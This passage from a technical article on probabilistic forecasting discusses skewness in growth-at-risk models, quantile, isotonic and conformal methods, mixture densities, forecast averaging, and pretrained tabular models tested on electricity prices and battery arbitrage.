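When financial conditions tighten, the lower quantiles fall sharply while the upper ones hardly move. The fitted distributions are left-skewed in recessions and closer to symmetric in expansions. According to *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), both the Federal Reserve Board and the New York Fed have adopted this approach.

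But a stable upper quantile and a falling lower one do not require a skewed distribution. Suppose that growth is Normal with mean 3% and standard deviation 1.5% in calm times, and Normal with mean 1% and standard deviation 2.7% when credit is tight. The 95% quantile is about 5.5% in both cases, while the 5% quantile falls from about 0.5% to about −3.5%. As in the two-weather example, growth is skewed only when the values from both conditions are pooled.

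Adrian and colleagues fitted a Normal distribution to economic growth, with a mean and log variance that depend on the explanatory variables, and it reproduced the asymmetric movement of the quantiles. They found that changes in location and scale matter most, while the skew-t distribution's two shape parameters are fairly stable and have little correlation with financial conditions. The Normal model scored slightly worse than the skew-t method on new data, but skewness may not be the reason, because the two methods also estimate the spread differently.

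### How much of the growth distribution is predictable

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, doubt that forecasters can predict even the spread. They split the information in a large set of economic series into a global factor, shared by real and financial variables, and a financial factor, which captures what is left in the financial variables. They applied the two-step method to forecasts from 1984 to 2019. Adding the financial factor made almost no difference to the scores one quarter ahead and very little four quarters ahead. None of the models gave advance warning of the 2008 recession.

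They also fit a Bayesian skew-t model to US growth from 1975 to 2019, with equations for location, scale and asymmetry, and a constant tail parameter. The data determine the path of the mean fairly well, but not the paths of the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis. The estimated probability of a recession varies a lot, almost entirely because the mean varies. The average growth rate in the worst 5% of cases stays a nearly constant distance below the mean. Results for twelve other rich countries are similar.

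Their model did not identify even the sign of the skewness, because it fit the data about equally well with a low mean and positive skewness or a high mean and negative skewness. Leaving out the erratic late 1970s removes the ambiguity and points to negative skewness.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Mark Gertler explains part of the disagreement. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues examine what financial data add beyond the information those data share with the real economy, whereas the index that Adrian and colleagues use includes that shared information. An index can therefore help forecast growth even if its purely financial part does not. But Gertler agrees that there are too few data to estimate precisely how financial indicators relate to anything beyond the mean. The United States had only one major financial crisis between the Second World War and 2020. The test by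 Adrian and colleagues covers 92 quarters, in which growth should fall below a correct 5% quantile fewer than five times.

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues disagree with Adrian and colleagues less about skewness than about whether changes in the spread are large and regular enough to forecast. They describe their finding that skewness and kurtosis are uninformative as consistent with Adrian and colleagues' results.

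### Newer work on growth

The most direct attempts to show that asymmetry matters use models with time-varying skewness. *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023) lets both the volatility and the skewness of economic shocks change over time. Its models reproduce the asymmetric effect of financial conditions, predict as much risk as quantile regression during the financial crisis, and forecast downside risk slightly more accurately over the whole test period. But the comparison with quantile regression does not isolate the effect of skewness, which would require a comparison with the same volatility model and symmetric shocks.

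*Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) supports the volatility explanation. It studies many US series over five decades and finds that tail risk is often asymmetric. Real activity mainly faces downside risk, while financial variables face upside risk in times of stress. A few common factors with changing volatility generate these patterns, and differences in the series' exposure to these factors explain more than half of the differences in asymmetry.

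Skewness also varies between countries. *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios* (2025) fits skew-t distributions to pooled quarterly growth in four countries since 2000 and finds minimal skewness in Germany and Italy. The outlier treatment in these data shrinks the falls of 2020, which may have reduced the estimated skewness.

A skew-t can also represent a judgment that past data cannot confirm. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) fits one to forecasts of US growth in 2008 based on the views of New York Fed staff, who were worried about financial conditions. The fitted distribution is strongly skewed to the left and puts a 25% probability on the economy shrinking. For the Federal Reserve Board's forecast, a point and a 70% interval, the paper uses a nearly Normal distribution with no skewness.

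## Forecasting without choosing one family

No family was best in every published comparison, and sometimes it is not worth searching further for the best one. If several families fit equally well, their forecasts usually differ only far out in the tails, where the data are not enough to choose between them. If the best family changes from hour to hour or season to season, part of the change is probably noise. For the German price spreads, when a family other than ST5 came first, it led by only 1.4% on average, so switching between families gained little.

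Residuals with two peaks are a stronger reason to stop choosing one family, because the Normal, Johnson SU and usual skew-t distributions have only one peak. The forecaster should first look for a missing explanatory variable, as in the two-weather example, but sometimes its value isn't known in time. Suppose a large power plant has an 80% chance of returning to service tomorrow. If it returns, the price is Normal with mean €60 and standard deviation €10. If it does not, the mean is €200 and the standard deviation €40. The overall mean is then €88 and the standard deviation €59. A Normal with those values gives a 26% chance of a price between €80 and €120, but the true chance is 2%.

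### Quantile regression

Quantile regression fits a separate equation for each quantile, using the coefficients that minimize the pinball loss at that quantile level. The coefficients can differ freely between levels, so the forecast can be skewed to the left on one day and to the right on another.

The separate equations can contradict each other. Suppose the 5% quantile of a price is 20 − 6x and the 10% quantile is 22 − 7x, where x is wind output in units of 10 GW. At 30 GW the 5% quantile is €2 and the 10% quantile is €1, which is impossible. Statisticians call this crossing, and sorting the quantiles removes it. Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, instead use a neural network to predict the probability that the price is below each of 31 thresholds. The training loss includes a penalty whenever a higher threshold gets a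 lower probability.

Quantile regression does not describe the distribution beyond its outermost levels. If the highest level is 99%, the forecaster knows only that 1% of the probability lies above that quantile. The method also does not model a zero mass separately. For a target that cannot be negative, the forecaster can set negative quantiles to zero, and the share of levels at zero is then the zero mass. This does not work for price changes, which can be positive or negative.

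### Isotonic distributional regression

Isotonic distributional regression starts from a point forecast and assumes only that a higher point forecast never makes low outcomes more likely. For each threshold, it sorts past days by point forecast and uses least squares to fit the probability of an outcome at or below the threshold. The fitted probability cannot rise as the point forecast rises, so the algorithm averages neighboring days that break this rule.

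Suppose the point forecasts on four past days were €20, €30, €40 and €50, and the prices turned out to be €25, €45, €35 and €60. The price was lower on the third day than on the second, although the forecast was higher. The method therefore pools those two days and assigns 50% probability each to €35 and €45 for any forecast from €30 to €40. A forecast of €25 is halfway between the first two forecasts, so the method averages their distributions, giving 50% to €25 and 25% each to €35 and €45. A forecast of €80 gets the same distribution as a forecast of €50, with all the probability on €60.

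The predicted prices therefore never leave the range of past prices. If days are independent, a window of 182 days has an 83% chance of containing no price above the true 99.9% quantile. Exact zeros need no special treatment, because the method puts probability on values that have occurred, including zero. The method is fast and has nothing to tune. But two days with the same point forecast get the same distribution, even if the wind forecast is much less certain on one of them.

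### Conformal adjustment

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on past days left out of fitting. If 90% of those errors were smaller than €25 in absolute value, the 90% interval is the point forecast plus or minus about €25. The interval then contains at least 90% of outcomes on average, whatever their distribution, provided that the past and new errors are equally likely to occur in any order. This condition fails when the market becomes more volatile. Even when it holds, coverage can be too high on calm days and too low on volatile ones.

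This version gives symmetric intervals. Conformalized quantile regression keeps the asymmetry of an existing interval and moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount. For each past day, the forecaster measures how far the outcome fell outside that day's interval, counting an outcome inside as a negative distance from the nearer end. If 90% of these distances are below €6, an interval from −€10 to €80 becomes −€16 to €86.

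Extreme levels need many past errors. With 28 errors, the highest level the method can guarantee is 28/29, or 96.6%. The method also cannot create a point mass at zero, because it only moves the ends of intervals.

### Mixtures of densities

A mixture density is a weighted sum of simpler densities, with weights that add up to 1:

f(y) = π₁f₁(y) + π₂f₂(y) + …

The power-plant example is a mixture of two Normals with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In a mixture density network, a neural network calculates each component's weight and parameters from the explanatory variables.

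A mixture of Normals can have any number of peaks, but far enough out its tails are as light as those of its widest component. For this reason, Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, use skew-t components of the ST2 type to forecast series with bubbles, such as natural gas prices. During a bubble, the forecast can have one peak for further growth and another for a collapse, and a point forecast between them describes neither outcome. They give more weight in training to days that start from extreme values. This makes the network's probabilities of extremes too high, so they recalibrate its probabilities afterwards on separate data.

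More flexible mixtures are harder to fit. Each skew-t component has five parameters, including its weight. The likelihood can also grow without limit if one component is centred on a single observation and its σ shrinks to zero. This can happen even with Normal components and no tied observations, and exact zeros make it more likely. A lower bound on σ prevents it. If zeros are common, the forecaster can make one component a point mass at zero, which gives the two-part model described earlier.

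### Averaging a Normal and a skewed forecast

A forecaster who cannot decide between a Normal and a skewed forecast can average their probabilities or their quantiles. The table shows this for the Johnson SU from the earlier worked example and a Normal with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Quantile | Normal | Johnson SU | Averaged quantiles | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
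| 1% | −25.8 | −21.8 | −23.8 | −24.5 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 37.9 | 52.2 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| 99.9% | 48.4 | 99.4 | 73.9 | 83.2 |

Averaging the probabilities keeps the heavy tail but halves its probability. Compared with averaging the quantiles, it gives a more extreme value at the 99.9% level but a less extreme one at the 99% level. If one forecast gives zero a probability of 30% and the other gives it none, averaging the probabilities gives zero a probability of 15%, while averaging the quantiles gives it none.

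With either method, the CRPS on any day is no worse than the average of the two forecasts' CRPS. Averaging the probabilities also keeps the log score at most 0.69 above the better forecast's, because the averaged density is at least half the better forecast's density. But averaging does not replace the checks for failed fits, because if one forecast is €64,000 too high, the mean of the combined forecast is still about €32,000 too high.

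Combining helps most when the forecasts make different mistakes. Hanus and Baruník compare their family-free network with a Johnson SU network on German prices. For 2021, a single run of each had a CRPS of 5.80, measured as an average pinball loss, and averaging the two forecasts lowered it to 4.78. Averaging four runs of the same network helped much less, giving 5.69 for the Johnson SU network and 5.55 for the family-free one. However, they describe the single runs as the best of four. If they picked those runs by their test scores, the combination had an unfair advantage.

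### Isotonic regression against a Johnson SU network

Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024), in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, test quantile regression, conformal prediction and isotonic regression on German and Spanish prices. All three start from the same point forecasts, made by LASSO regressions with about 250 coefficients. The benchmarks are Normal errors around those point forecasts and the Johnson SU network of Marcjasz and colleagues. The table gives the average pinball loss over 99 quantiles. The first period runs from late June 2019 to the end of 2020.

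| Forecast | Germany 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Spain 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1.408 | 4.370 | 10.878 | 4.641 | 1.018 | 4.166 | 7.412 | 4.735 |
| Quantile regression | 1.350 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 | 0.976 | 4.034 | 7.136 | 4.723 |
| Conformal | 1.369 | 4.399 | 10.864 | 4.582 | 1.014 | 4.208 | 7.371 | 4.699 |
| Isotonic | 1.422 | 4.389 | 10.926 | 4.336 | 0.986 | 4.179 | 7.268 | 4.361 |
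| Average of the last three | 1.310 | 3.970 | 10.199 | 4.215 | 0.938 | 3.832 | 6.983 | 4.369 |
| Johnson SU network | 1.342 | 5.395 | 13.375 | 5.265 | 0.989 | 4.627 | 8.299 | 4.379 |

In Germany, isotonic regression had a loss about 18% lower than the Johnson SU network's from 2021 onwards. Normal errors around the same point forecasts also beat the network in those years, so this result is not evidence against the Johnson SU shape. The regressions used training windows as short as 56 days and could adapt quickly to the energy crisis, while the network kept settings its designers had chosen on German data from 2015 to 2018. Networks that assume no distribution family had the same difficulty. Hanus and Baruník's also lost clearly to quantile regression from 2021 onwards.

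The forecasts with Normal errors are a fairer comparison, although they already average four Normals with different spreads. The loss from conformal prediction stayed within 3% of theirs in every period, so replacing the Normal with another symmetric shape changed little. Quantile regression was better in every period, by up to 5%. Isotonic regression ranged from 1% worse to 8% better, and improved most in 2023, when prices were calming down. Averaging the three methods' predicted probabilities lowered the loss by 6% to 9% in every period.

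Isotonic regression was less reliable in the tails. It did worse than the Normal errors on the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles in both countries in 2021 and 2022, by up to 14%. The Johnson SU network had the lowest tail loss in Germany in the first period, though its lead over the averaged forecast was not significant.

All three methods add little computing time to the point forecasts, which took about three hours for the whole test in one market. Isotonic regression and conformal prediction each added less than half a minute, and quantile regression added 10 to 15 minutes. The network took over six hours, and Lipiecki and colleagues estimate that tuning it again would take two to three weeks.

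### Pretrained models for tabular data

A pretrained model is a large neural network already trained on many datasets, often synthetic ones. The user supplies past outcomes and explanatory variables, and the network returns a distribution for a new case without changing its weights. TabPFN returns a probability for each of many bins, while TabICL returns quantiles.

In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (March 2026), Izbicki and Rodrigues tested three such models on 39 datasets. Their main measure is a proper score for densities, ∫f² − 2f(y), where f is the predicted density and y is the observed outcome. A pretrained model had the best score on 82% of datasets with 50 observations, on 92% with 1,000, and on 12 of the 16 datasets large enough to provide 20,000.

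TabPFN and TabICL did not always do best. With 50 observations, a Student's t regression with a penalty on its coefficients ranked slightly ahead of TabICL on average, and on one dataset a lognormal model beat TabPFN. On another dataset, whose outcomes cluster on certain values, a network trained on that data beat TabPFN even with 20,000 observations, which suggests caution for targets with many zeros. With 5,000 or more observations, TabPFN's calibration was only average, and mixture density networks were usually best calibrated. The tests did not include a Johnson SU or skew-t model, and they split the training and test data randomly, so they show little about performance in changing markets.

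A second benchmark, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), covers 101 datasets and more than 40 models and variants. In its September results, the pretrained models EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 had the best average ranks on the CRPS, at 8.72 and 8.73. The leading group was significantly better than boosted trees with a Normal output. Adding a conformal adjustment to TabICL did not improve its proper scores. In separate experiments, Landsgesell and colleagues retrained TabPFN on various scores, and training on a score did not always give the best result on that score.

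### Pretrained models for electricity prices and batteries

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* compares nine pretrained models with a Johnson SU network in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. Retuned every year and retrained every day, the network beat LASSO regression with conformal intervals in all three markets, which suggests that outdated settings contributed to its poor results in the previous study.

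TabPFN-3's CRPS was 14.5% lower than the network's in Germany, 12.3% lower in Poland and 12.4% lower in Spain. All three TabPFN versions were significantly better than the network in every market. Most models built for time series did worse. Two versions of Chronos-2 were significantly better than the network only in Poland, and Moirai-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were not significantly better in any market.

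The study also simulates a 1 MWh battery with a cost of €25 per cycle. The buying and selling orders either both succeed or both fail. One strategy places orders without price limits, while the others use quantile forecasts as limits. The strictest version uses the 75% quantile for buying and the 25% quantile for selling. The table gives total profits in euros over the five years for the TabPFN version adapted to time series and for the network.

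| Market | TabPFN, no limits | Johnson SU, no limits | TabPFN, strictest limits | Johnson SU, strictest limits | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 132,716 | 130,434 | 85,416 | 86,123 | 143,474 |
| Poland | 106,060 | 104,132 | 72,513 | 73,731 | 123,439 |
| Spain | 64,595 | 63,183 | 42,150 | 46,714 | 77,558 |

This version of TabPFN had a CRPS 10% to 13% lower than the network's, but its profits without limits were only about 2% higher. Under the strictest limits, the network's profits were higher by 11% in Spain and by less than 2% in the other two markets. The study does not test whether the differences in profit are statistically significant. The strictest limits also reduced the network's profits by 26% to 34%, so its advantage matters mainly to owners who will give up income to avoid large losses.

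TimesFM illustrates the problem of the outermost quantile because it forecasts only the nine deciles, from 10% to 90%. Its profits were identical with limits at the 5% and 95% quantiles and with limits at 10% and 90%, presumably because the outer deciles were used in place of the missing quantiles.

Pretrained models also have practical limits. TabPFN-3 is not free for commercial use, and two older versions ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card when the data had 20,000 observations and 384 variables. Besher and colleagues found in their own tests that no single approach to probabilistic forecasting dominated.

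### What a parametric family still offers

A fitted family gives a smooth density and a probability for any outcome, including prices higher than any in the data. A company that needs the 99.9% quantile cannot get it from 99 fitted percentiles or from half a year of past errors. The estimate from a fitted family depends on its assumed tail, but the forecaster can state that assumption and compare it with others. The forecaster can also combine the approaches, using quantile regression between the 5% and 95% levels and a fitted family beyond them.

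A family also needs fewer coefficients than quantile regression. With eight explanatory variables and linear effects, a four-parameter family has at most 36, while quantile regression at 99 levels has 891. The difference matters when all of them must be estimated from a year of daily data.

Distributional regression's coefficients are also easier to interpret. In the battery example, one coefficient shows how solar output changes the standard deviation. With a suitable family, another can show whether wind output makes the distribution more skewed. Quantile regression spreads the same information over many equations, and a pretrained model provides no such coefficients.

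Finally, families such as the Johnson SU have closed formulas for their quantiles. The battery study used Johnson's original parameterization for this reason. Once the network has produced the four parameters for an hour, the trader can calculate a price limit at any quantile level directly, and the quantiles never cross.
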